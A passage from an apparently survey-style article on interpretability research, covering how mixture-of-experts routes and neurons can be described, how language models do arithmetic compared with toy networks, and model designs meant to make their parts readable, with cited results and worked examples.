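Routes divide tokens into much finer groups than single experts do. With 32 experts per layer, there are $32^9$ possible routes through nine layers, or about 35 trillion. The sample contained 10 million tokens. Sorting tokens nine times will usually give more uniform groups than sorting them once, whatever the criterion.

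Ye and colleagues ran a comparison that partly addresses this. Because a router computes weighted sums of the hidden state $h$, they could split $h$ exactly into two perpendicular parts:

$$h=h^{\text{vis}}+h^{\text{blind}} .$$

The router's scores depend on $h^{\text{vis}}$ but not on $h^{\text{blind}}$. If a router reads only the first coordinate, for example, a hidden state of $(3,4)$ splits into $h^{\text{vis}} = (3,0)$ and $h^{\text{blind}} = (0,4)$. The team sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer using $h^{\text{vis}}$, $h^{\text{blind}}$ or the whole of $h$, then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers.

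| Basis for the groups | Different tokens in a sample of 10 |
|---|---|
| The part the router sees | 4.3 |
| The part it doesn't see | 1.1 |
| The whole hidden state | 1.4 |

An automated check rated at least 95% of the groups interpretable in each of the three cases, so the part the router uses isn't easier to interpret than the rest. However, the groups from that part contain different words with a similar role, while the other groups mostly repeat one token.

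The information the router uses also changes quickly with depth. In the six models the team studied, the part visible to the router predicted the first-ranked expert in its own layer about 99% of the time, but the first-ranked expert in the next layer only about 35%. Successive choices therefore reflect different properties of a token, which would explain why a sequence of choices is more specific than any single choice.

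### Surface features that the router hardly sees

Ye and colleagues found that information about a token's language, identity and position was mostly in the part of the hidden state that the router doesn't use. This seems to contradict the evidence that a token often goes to the same experts regardless of context.

Depth explains some of the conflict, because surface features affected routing more in the earliest and final layers. But Hayashi and colleagues also found a strong effect of token identity in a middle layer.

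A more general explanation is that tokens and their functions usually go together. Suppose a router detects articles but doesn't distinguish "the" from "a", and sends both to expert 5. A study of tokens would correctly find that "the" always goes to expert 5, yet a classifier trained on the part of the input visible to the router couldn't identify the token. Token identity would predict the routing very well even though the router doesn't use it. It is a less reliable predictor when a token has several functions, as the colon does.

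The visible part's small size may also exaggerate the difference. It has at most one dimension per expert in the layer, so in gpt-oss-20b it has at most 32 of the 2,880 dimensions. A part this small would probably contain less information about almost anything. Comparing it with random parts of the same size would show whether routers really filter out surface features, but Ye and colleagues don't report this comparison for their surface-feature tests.

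### Forcing tokens onto a route

If a route has a meaning, sending a token along it should change what the model does. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested this mainly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They built each target route from the experts that most often ranked first for a set of example tokens, then raised those experts' router scores so the router would select them.

Forcing colons in Python code onto the route of colons in clock times made the model write strings of digits instead of types. Digits made up 79% of the output, compared with 9% normally and 2% with a random route. Part of the effect came from the model continuing what it had started, since changing the route only for the first four tokens it wrote still produced 60% digits.

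Routes for topics had a weaker effect. A route built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random route did. But their total probability was still only 0.8%, and the generated text hardly changed. Of the nine topics tested, the effect was strong for religion and money, weak for law, and unreliable for the other six. Forcing the route for nature made words about nature less likely and words about religion more likely.

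The intervention also increases the chosen expert's weight in the layer's output. An expert that naturally ranks first has a weight of about 0.42, and raising its score increased this to about 0.96. In a separate test with religion, the effect remained when the weight was set near its natural level but disappeared at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts. Random experts didn't reproduce the effect at any weight, so the choice of expert matters too.

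These results show that a route can influence the output, but they don't show that the model normally relies on it. When Athmaram and colleagues removed one naturally chosen expert, they found no reliable loss specific to the topic, perhaps because other experts compensated. They didn't test removing a whole route. The effects also carried over poorly to other models. Forcing the religion route had no positive effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In OLMoE, the clock-time route produced digits only after a correction to the experts' weights, and only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

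### Neurons spread over many experts

Zhou and colleagues looked for specialisation below the level of the expert. They gave each neuron an importance score for a domain such as medicine, mathematics or code:

$$I=\lVert w\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t\bigl(p(t)\,a(t)\bigr)^2} .$$

Here $a(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $p(t)$ is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, and $w$ is the vector the neuron writes. A neuron scores highly if it contributes a lot to the layer's output on that domain's text.

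In six models, the team selected the most important neurons in each layer and compared the selections between different samples of text:

| Share of neurons selected | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51–68% | 8–13% | 1% |
| 6.25% | 58–74% | 15–24% | 6.25% |

The same neurons might be selected for two samples of medical text merely because both samples use the same experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, picked at random. The actual overlap at 6.25% was 22 to 40 percentage points higher on average, depending on the model, so the samples also overlap in which neurons matter inside an expert.

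These neurons are spread unevenly over experts that also serve other domains. Suppose medicine accounts for 10% of a layer's single-domain neurons but 30% of those in one expert. That expert has three times the expected share of medical neurons, although 70% of its single-domain neurons belong to other subjects. Experts with a significantly raised share for a domain made up 13% to 23% of all experts and held 66% to 83% of the neurons specific to that domain. They also tended to receive more of that domain's text. This explains how researchers can find an expert that favours medicine in some studies but no expert devoted to medicine in others.

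The researchers defined the domains by their choice of datasets, and the neurons selected depended on the form of the text as well as its subject. For multiple-choice questions and longer answers on the same subject, the selected neurons overlapped by only about 35%. The method also does not describe the neurons it selects, and in OLMoE a selection of 6.25% contains 4,096 neurons per layer.

An expert can be hard to describe even when it is as small as a neuron. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* calls its rank-1 experts monosemantic by construction. But based on the ten words that each of 8,192 experts promoted most, it classifies only about 15% as clear specialists in one category and 65% as moderately polysemantic. Some of the clear specialists did have the expected effect. For example, blocking one expert for words about time made such words 34% less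 likely on relevant prompts.

### Accuracy and length

The best unit also depends on how long the description has to stay valid. Zhou and colleagues found that the importance of individual neurons kept changing during pre-training, the main phase of training, even when the importance of whole experts looked stable. The median correlations between neuron rankings at neighbouring checkpoints were 0.84 to 0.94 during pre-training, and above 0.99 during the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A list of important neurons made during pre-training may therefore go out of date sooner than a list of important experts.

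The four approaches can't be ranked by their published scores, because the scores measure different things. Herbst and colleagues predict an expert's strongest contributions, Lasy and colleagues predict when the router selects it, and Zhou and colleagues predict which neurons matter for a subject. Ye and colleagues judge whether tokens on the same route belong together, but don't use a description to predict the routes of new tokens. Even with a common test, accuracy alone wouldn't be enough to choose between them. The router's weights predict every choice perfectly, but in OLMoE they consist of 2,048 numbers per expert.

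## The same kind of task in toy networks and in language models

Researchers have exact formulas for neurons in small networks trained only to add, but mostly rough descriptions of units in language models, which handle many kinds of text. Either the network or the task could explain the difference. Language models can also add, so researchers can compare the two kinds of network on roughly the same task.

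### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one part at a time with that part's output on an unrelated problem. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where neurons in the upper 16 layers, half of the model, produce the answer. For each operation, 200 neurons in each of those layers, about 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to produce the answer.

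Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is strongly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third does the same for numbers between 140 and 165. The first two both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178, but 158 is the only number whose score all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the model adds together the effects of many rules instead of following an ordered procedure.

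To test whether the selected heads and layers were enough, they divided the right answer's score by the highest score of any answer. They then rescaled this ratio so that 0 is the ratio when every part outputs its average and 1 is the full model's ratio. The result was 0.96 on average. This isn't an accuracy, because a model can get 0.96 on a question it answers wrongly. If the right answer scores 19.6 and a wrong one scores 20, the ratio is 0.98. If the averaged model's ratio is 0.5, the rescaled value is $(0.98-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.96$.

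The team compared the problems that activate each neuron most with the problems that fit each rule, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the two sets overlapped by more than 60%. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. The standard is lenient because many of the problems that activate a neuron most can break the rule, and because every range and every remainder is a separate rule, which gives each neuron many chances to match.

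The rules also predict behaviour only roughly. A neuron whose rule is "the first number is even" may not activate for some even numbers. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for a rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by only 29 points from an average of 95%, partly because neurons for other rules still supported the answer. The problems that the model got wrong had more neurons with a fitting rule than those it got right, but the neurons supported the right answer slightly less strongly on the problems it got wrong, a difference that the rules don't describe.

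### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a later Llama model. They proposed that all three use a version of the clock algorithm from the modular-addition networks. They approximated the activation vector for a number $a$ by

$$h_a\approx C\,B(a),$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix and $B(a)$ contains nine values: $a$ itself, and the cosine and sine of $2\pi a/T$ for $T=2$, 5, 10 and 100. The period 2 records whether the number is even, and the period 10 records its last digit. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix.

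As a test, they ran GPT-J on one problem and inserted the activation for a number from another problem, to see how far the model moved towards the second answer. They then inserted only the helix approximation, or only the nine directions in which the activations vary most. The table gives the effect of each as a share of the effect of the full activation, using the best layer in each case:

| Task | Helix | Nine main directions |
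|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 86% | 73% |
| $a-23$ | 95% | 83% |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% |
| $a\times1.5$ | 66% | 85% |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 68% | 71% |

The helix does better than an equally small general summary on addition and subtraction, but worse on the other three tasks. In one of those three, the model only has to repeat $a$, so its activations must contain something useful about numbers that the helix leaves out.

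Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the helices through GPT-J. Attention heads copy them to the last position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When they replaced these neurons' inputs with formulas made of waves and straight lines, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance with the real values. Each formula has 27 adjustable numbers, enough to fit many patterns.

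They didn't manage to isolate the step that would make this the clock algorithm, which is turning the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$. The evidence that the helix for $a+b$ matters was also weaker in the Llama model.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

A range rule and a wave can both describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(2\pi(s-65)/100)$, where $s$ is the sum, and the neuron fires when this exceeds 0.59. It will fire for sums from about 50 to 80, as a range rule would say. But under the wave description, it will also fire for sums from about 150 to 180, unless another term in its formula prevents this. The two descriptions therefore make different predictions, even if both fit most of the data.

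It is harder to decide whether the neurons carry out an algorithm. If many neurons each respond to a range or a remainder of the sum, their combined output depends on the sum, and a few waves may approximate that output well. A bag of heuristics could therefore also produce a helix for $a+b$. Similarly, in the dispute over networks that combine permutations, cosets left traces that looked like matrix multiplication. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models an open problem.

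Anthropic's 2025 tracing of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits parts of both accounts. The researchers extracted features with a method similar to a sparse autoencoder and traced how they affect one another. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another combines the final 6 and the final 9 to get a last digit of 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

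The model needs an intermediate step like "6 plus 9" because a single unit can't detect a sum exactly. A unit that reads two numbers directly has an input of the form $f(a)+g(b)$, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the unit fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then at least one of the other two inputs must be positive, and the unit also fires on a sum of 4 or 6. Whatever the overall algorithm, the first units that combine the two numbers can only follow partial rules.

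The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active on text that doesn't mention addition. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because the year is 1959 plus the volume number. It is active in a table of astronomical measurements too, where the next number is a starting minute plus a duration. Someone who saw only these passages would probably call the feature polysemantic, and would find the short description, 6 plus 9, only if they already suspected addition.

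### How the tokens change the task

Even simple addition can be a different task for different models, because they divide numbers into tokens differently. Llama3-8B represents every number up to 999 as one token, while other models use one token per digit. Nikankin and colleagues warned that these other models might work differently.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested the effect of tokenisation by training models from scratch on addition. When a number took several tokens, the models had to do modular addition, computing each token of the answer modulo 1000. For example, in 123,700 + 456,800, the last token is 500, because 700 + 800 is 1500. These models learned circular representations. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representations varied with the optimiser. Whether a model resembles the modular-addition networks can therefore depend on whether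 tokenisation makes its task modular.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three 10-digit numbers and wrote the answer one digit at a time from the left. Each digit depends on a carry from columns that the model hasn't written yet. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ places further right, define

$$\Phi=\sum_{j\ge1}\frac{r_j}{10^j}.$$

The carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds digit, $\Phi$ is $1.4+0.11=1.51$, so the carry is 1.

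Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some noise and then rounds it down. If the noise were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the model would estimate a true value of 0.98 as 1 or more about 34% of the time, and a value of 0.90 only 2% of the time. The model's errors clustered near such rounding thresholds, and the activations in the final layer changed smoothly with $\Phi$. Unlike the rules for Llama's neurons, this description predicts when the model will go wrong. But it describes the layer as a whole and doesn't assign a role to any neuron. It is also based mainly on the final layer, so it doesn't explain how earlier layers compute the estimate.

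### Whether the labels survive a change of wording

A description of an arithmetic neuron should still hold when the same problem appears in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) by giving three Llama models problems written as symbols, Python code and words. The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats, most strongly at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

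These neurons help produce the answer, so copying their activations from a correct run largely copies the answer. The repair would probably work even if the error came from elsewhere, such as an attention head that passed on the wrong number. It shows that the formats share the final steps, but is weaker evidence about why the model failed.

The neurons' labels were less consistent across formats than their effects. Naganna and colleagues sorted the rules into families, such as result ranges and result remainders, and allowed a neuron to belong to several. In Llama-3-8B, 54% of the shared neurons for addition had the same families in all three formats, compared with only 20% to 25% for the other operations. Counting partial matches, the average overlap between two formats was 0.75, well above chance. However, the families don't specify which range or remainder a neuron responds to, so a neuron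 with the same families in every format may still need a different detailed description in each.

### Why small networks are easier to describe

Comparing three cases helps to separate the possible reasons:

| Condition | Modular-addition network | Addition in a language model | Ordinary text in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known right answer | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Researchers can test every input | Yes | For small numbers | No |
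| Mathematics offers a vocabulary | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| The network learns nothing else | Yes | No | No |
| Training removes leftovers | Yes, with weight decay | Partly | Not known |

The first three conditions help. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) examined small networks on all $p^2$ pairs of numbers and found that a few waves were necessary and sufficient for modular addition and subtraction. When networks learned addition together with finding the larger of two numbers, the paper tested necessity and sufficiency only for addition. Finding a maximum lacks the cyclic structure that makes waves a natural description.

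But these conditions can't explain the gap between the first two columns of the table. Kantamneni and Tegmark knew the right answers, tested the models on all 10,000 sums of numbers below 100, and used the same mathematics as the toy studies. Yet their formulas preserved about 75% of performance. Nanda and colleagues used simpler formulas for most of the neurons in their small network, and these hardly raised its loss. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the description of the small network is clearly more accurate.

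One likely reason is that a language model also uses its neurons for other tasks. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, rare features shared neurons, and the networks sometimes left out a feature that was rarer than the others. Arithmetic is presumably a small part of a language model's training text, so arithmetic features probably share neurons too. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so more than half also mattered for another operation. Their rules don't describe what these neurons do on text without arithmetic.

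Ordinary language makes specialised parts even harder to describe, because it has a huge number of features, some far more common than others, and there is no agreed list of them to check a description against.

Leftovers from earlier in training may be another reason. In the modular-addition network, weight decay removed the memorised solution after the general one had formed. In Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues saw the heuristics build up gradually, with no sign that a different mechanism replaced them. At earlier checkpoints, the neurons that kept their heuristics until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' effect, and the others slowly lost importance. The heuristics worked well enough from early on, so training may have put little pressure on the model to replace them with a single algorithm.

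Some changes in the data don't affect how easy it is to understand what a network learns. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, more varied data made induction heads form later, but the networks still learned the same rule. The tokens in *Convergent Evolution* had a larger effect because they changed which strategies could solve the task.

### Choosing tasks that are easy to understand

Researchers usually study tasks that they expect to understand, so their success rate is a poor guide to other tasks. Suppose only 5% of the tasks a network performs have a mechanism that people can describe briefly. If researchers study 80% of those tasks and 5% of the rest, the tasks with such a mechanism that they study make up 4% of all tasks, and the ones without it make up 4.75%. They would then succeed on about 46% of the tasks they study, although only 5% of all tasks have a mechanism that people can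 describe briefly.

Besides the task, researchers studying arithmetic chose which models and problems to analyse. Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on GPT-J because its neurons are easier to analyse, although it solved 80.5% of the problems, compared with 98% for the Llama model. Like Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues, they traced mechanisms on problems that the models answered correctly. The smallest model in Naganna and colleagues' study solved only 21% of the multiplication problems written in symbols, so the mechanism found for symbolic multiplication describes a minority of cases. Nikankin and colleagues' figure of 91% applies only to the 1.5% of neurons that mattered most. Anthropic acknowledges that it published cases where its method gave useful results, and that there were many others where it didn't.

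Researchers who are less selective about which parts of a network they study tend to find fewer clear descriptions. When OpenAI explained every neuron in GPT-2 XL, most of the explanations scored poorly. Selection also affects the results from toy networks. Most of the small transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained on modular addition didn't arrange the numbers in circles.

### What toy networks predicted correctly

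Even if their tasks are unrepresentative, toy networks are useful when their mechanisms also appear in large models, as some do. Researchers worked out how induction heads operate in two-layer models and later found them in much larger ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark found circular number representations in language models because they knew what to look for from the modular-addition networks.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks which parts of a finding carry over to other models. He followed attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, trained from several random seeds. These heads developed similarly in all the models, but appeared earlier and became stronger in the larger ones. Their positions were less consistent across models. Researchers could therefore use a small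 model to predict what kind of head a larger one will contain, but not exactly where it will be.

These successes are also a selected sample, since a mechanism that researchers look for in a large model and don't find is less likely to become well known. And a prediction from toy networks can be right in general but wrong in detail. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that a Llama model uses its ordinary base-10 addition for months, weekdays and hours. Since the modular-addition networks solved the same kind of task as adding hours on a 24-hour clock, one might have expected the model to place the hours on a circle with 24 positions. The model does use waves, as the toy networks suggested, but their periods come mostly from the decimal system. For "four hours after 18:00", neurons with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 contributed strongly in the right directions. For four hours after 22:00, ordinary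 addition gives 26, so the model needs a further step to reach 2:00, which a network trained only on the clock would not need.

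## Models trained so that their parts can be read

Some researchers test why units are hard to describe by building models without a suspected cause. If units are hard to describe because a layer has too few neurons, because experts are too large or because every neuron connects to thousands of others, removing that cause should make descriptions more accurate. This is a more direct test than comparing toy networks with language models, which differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate one cause.

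### Discouraging neurons from sharing features

One of the simplest changes is to replace the neurons' activation function. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight among all the neurons in the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} .$$

When two neurons receive inputs of 4 and 1, they output 3.81 and 0.05, so the stronger one suppresses almost all of the weaker one's output. If both inputs are 4, each neuron outputs only 2, so a feature loses strength when the network spreads it over several neurons.

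*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that the SoLU activation function significantly increased the share of neurons that people could match with a concept, with little or no loss in performance. The judgements were blinded, but they rested on a quick look at each neuron, which is a weaker test than predicting its activations on new text. The team also found signs that SoLU made some features clearer by making others even harder to interpret. This makes sense if the cause is a shortage of neurons, because SoLU discourages neurons from sharing features without adding any neurons. Changing the activation function alone can't show what would happen in a layer with more neurons, but *Interpretability Isn't Free*, a LessWrong post, takes the result as a hint that part of the problem is insoluble.

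### More neurons, with fewer active at once

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tested the effect of layer width using small language models trained on written records of chess games. The moves determine the position of every piece, so the researchers could compare neurons with a list of known facts about the board. For each fact, they found the neuron that detected it best, then averaged these neurons' F1 scores to get a measure they call "coverage".

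Coverage rose as the neuron layers got wider. A model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached 0.53, while a sparse autoencoder trained on a narrower model reached 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters. Limiting how many neurons could be active at once usually raised coverage too, though the strictest limits weren't always best. These results support the idea that neurons mix features for lack of room. But coverage uses only the best neuron for each fact, so a wider layer also gains from having more candidates.

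Wider layers need more computation, so Yang and colleagues built MoE-X, a mixture-of-experts model that runs two of its eight experts for each token. Its neurons use ReLU, and its router tends to select experts in which few neurons will be active. To estimate that number with little computation, the router models the inputs to an expert's $D$ neurons as draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. About $D\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$ neurons should then have positive inputs and be active, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, the estimate is 325 active neurons when $\mu/\sigma$ is −1 and 47 when it is −2.

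The chess models in this table use the same number of parameters per token. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons reveal the whole board.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary transformer with ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Ordinary transformer with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
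| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the gain in coverage came from using experts. ReLU accounted for nearly all of MoE-X's further gain in reconstruction, and the special router added little. But ReLU lowered both scores in the ordinary transformer, so sparse activity didn't help by itself. The expert models also had four times as many neurons per layer to choose from. MoE-X still scored well below the widest ordinary model, which reached 0.53 with half as many neurons, though the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

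Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on ordinary text and tested descriptions of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons. A language model wrote each description, then used it to predict whether the neuron would activate on each of 200 passages, half of which did activate it. The activating passages came equally from all levels of activation, so the test wasn't limited to the strongest cases. Descriptions of neurons in the small MoE-X did about as well as descriptions of sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small, and those for a larger MoE-X did better. The test measures how well descriptions predict when a neuron activates, but not what the model loses without that neuron.

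MoE-X's parts are easier to describe, and its performance is only slightly worse. On one standard collection of web text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for a standard mixture of experts of the same size. GPT-2 Small had 22.8, but it uses 124 million parameters per token and MoE-X uses 180 million, so that comparison favours MoE-X.

### Very many small experts

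If an expert is hard to describe because it has to handle many kinds of input, a model with far more experts should have clearer ones. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, gave each layer 262,144 experts. Storing so many separately would take too much memory, so the model assembles them from parts. In one version, it has 512 lower halves and 512 upper halves, and expert $(i,j)$ computes

$$E_{ij}(x)=V_j\,\sigma(U_i x+b_i)+c_j ,$$

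where $U_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the lower half and $V_j$ and $c_j$ to the upper. There are $512^2=262{,}144$ combinations. The better-performing of the two versions averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks with 4.1 billion parameters, while an ordinary model with 3.8 billion, trained on the same amount of text, averaged 52.0%. The gaps at two smaller sizes were similar.

Monet's training objective also encourages specialisation directly. Besides a penalty for using experts unequally, it includes an "ambiguity loss" of $1-\max_i g_i$, where the $g_i$ are the router's weights for the available halves. The loss is 0.1 if the router gives one half a weight of 0.9, and 0.75 if it divides its weight equally among four. This encourages the router to concentrate its weight on one half, but not to group related inputs. The ambiguity loss is zero even if the router sends commas, spices and injuries to the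 same expert, as long as it gives that choice full weight each time.

Brain-inspired modular training, a 2023 method by Liu and colleagues, instead encourages modular connections. It gives each neuron a position and adds a penalty proportional to $\sum d_{ij}|w_{ij}|$, the sum of each weight's size times the length of its connection. The penalty for a weight of 0.5 is four times as large over a distance of 4 as over a distance of 1, so training favours strong links between neighbours. The original demonstrations were mostly diagrams of small networks in which the modules were visible. As with Filan and colleagues' clusters, strong links within a group of neurons don't guarantee that the group has a function people can name.

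The evidence about single experts in Monet consists of examples, and some of the experts' labels don't fit those examples well. In the ten strongest examples for an expert labelled "Bay Areas", the active token is "Bay" three times and "Water" seven times, mostly in the names of water authorities. An expert labelled "Chemical Compounds" responds to sulphur dioxide, the name "Formula F2", and the thyroid hormones T3 and T4. "A letter before a number" would describe many of this expert's examples better.

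Ablation gives stronger evidence about groups of experts. In a version of Monet trained on code, Park and colleagues assigned experts to programming languages according to the router's preferences, then removed each language's experts in turn. They measured the share of problems that the model solved in at least one of 100 attempts:

| Experts removed | Change for that language, in points | Average change for the other five |
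|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

Removing the experts for an academic subject also harmed mainly that subject. But these groups are large, averaging 2.2% of the experts, or about 5,800 per layer, and the experts in a group could all do different things. Park and colleagues found that removing subject-specific neurons from an ordinary model did more damage to other subjects, but they removed 6% of its neurons on average, so one would expect more damage.

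In Yang and colleagues' chess test, the two versions of Monet had coverage of 0.312 and 0.283, below the ordinary transformer's 0.356. The team, which was testing a rival design, suspects that Monet's experts can't act independently. If a token needs experts (1,1) and (2,2), the router must select lower halves 1 and 2 and upper halves 1 and 2, which also activates experts (1,2) and (2,1). With equal weights, each of the four contributes a quarter. Monet's results therefore don't show what 262,144 separate experts would do.

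*Interpretable by Construction*, a status report on LessWrong, describes an attempt to build on Monet with tiny experts that each have their own weights. The developer wants these experts to resemble the features that sparse autoencoders find. Pools of experts have specialised in code, biomedical text and academic citations without labels. But the developer has not yet shown that single experts are monosemantic or that their functions explain the model's behaviour. The experiments so far used fewer than a billion parameters and ran for under a day.

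A commenter on the report warned that a combination of units could have a meaning that none of them has alone. For example, one unit might mean "dog" when active alone, another might mean "cat", and the two together might mean "bird". The model can use up to 12 experts per layer for each token, so many such combinations are possible. The developer plans to check whether pairs of experts are active together more often than chance predicts. That check could produce false positives, because an expert for hospitals and one for diseases would often be active together even if each had a single meaning.

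### Giving each expert its own output

Even if every expert has a clear job, the layer's output can be hard to read, because a standard layer adds the experts' outputs together in the same coordinates. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) removes this overlap. The paper's layer has 768 experts and 768 output coordinates. Each expert reads the whole hidden state but writes to only one coordinate, and the router selects 38 experts per token.

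The first test used an artificial task with 32 hidden causes, each of which makes some bits likely to be on. The model sees one noisy set of bits and predicts another set produced by the same cause. Ordinary models, standard mixture-of-experts models and wide-expert models were equally accurate. The choice of experts revealed the cause about equally well in both expert models, but the output coordinates of the wide-expert model mixed fewer causes. Removing one wide expert's output also affected predictions for fewer causes than removing the same number of coordinates from the standard mixture-of-experts model.

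For language models, a judge model described each output coordinate from 20 passages that strongly activated it, then rated how well the description fitted the next 20. Because vague descriptions fit almost anything, Mankash and colleagues also rated a description borrowed from another coordinate. If a coordinate's own description scores $r$ and the borrowed one scores $q$, the coordinate's specificity is $(r-q)/(1-q)$.

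| Model | Loss on new text | Right description | Borrowed description | Specificity | Specificity after random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.452 | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| Wide experts | 2.417 | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

The standard expert model has the highest raw score, but only because its descriptions are vague. Rotating the axes made no real difference in the first two models, as expected when no axis has a special role. This doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, who studied neurons inside experts rather than the layer's output. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.489 on the ordinary model, so the wide experts gave about the same result without a second network.

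The result comes from one trained model of each kind and covers only strong activations. The design also makes two changes at once, separating the experts' outputs and leaving all but 38 of the 768 coordinates at zero for each token. Testing an ordinary layer that keeps only its 38 largest outputs would show how much of the gain comes from sparse activity alone. The more readable model was also worse at predicting tokens. The standard expert model gave the correct token about 1.2 times as much probability, while using only 3% more computation per token and a third more parameters.

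The ablation evidence from the language model is limited. After "A right angle is 90", the model predicted "degrees" with a probability of 0.715. Removing four coordinates with labels such as "measurement numbers" lowered the score for "degrees" by 1.79, far more than removing random sets did, but the word's probability fell only to 0.670. If no other score had changed, the probability would have fallen to about 0.30. The scores of competing words must therefore have fallen almost as much, so the four coordinates evidently do more than support "degrees".

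### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* notes that this also rules out interference weights, which are connections that exist only because features overlap.

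The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did it well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit made the sparse model much worse at the task.

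The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the output. Only some of the circuit's parts respond to one thing throughout the training data.

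Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict errors on new inputs, which is a strong test of a description. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. If it used two whenever the average exceeded 0.07, two open brackets among 20 tokens would give 0.1, and the model would correctly close a nested list with two. Among 40 tokens, they would give 0.05, and the model would wrongly use one. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model wrongly close a flat list with two. The full sparse model made both errors, and ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

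The researchers studied three circuits in detail, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

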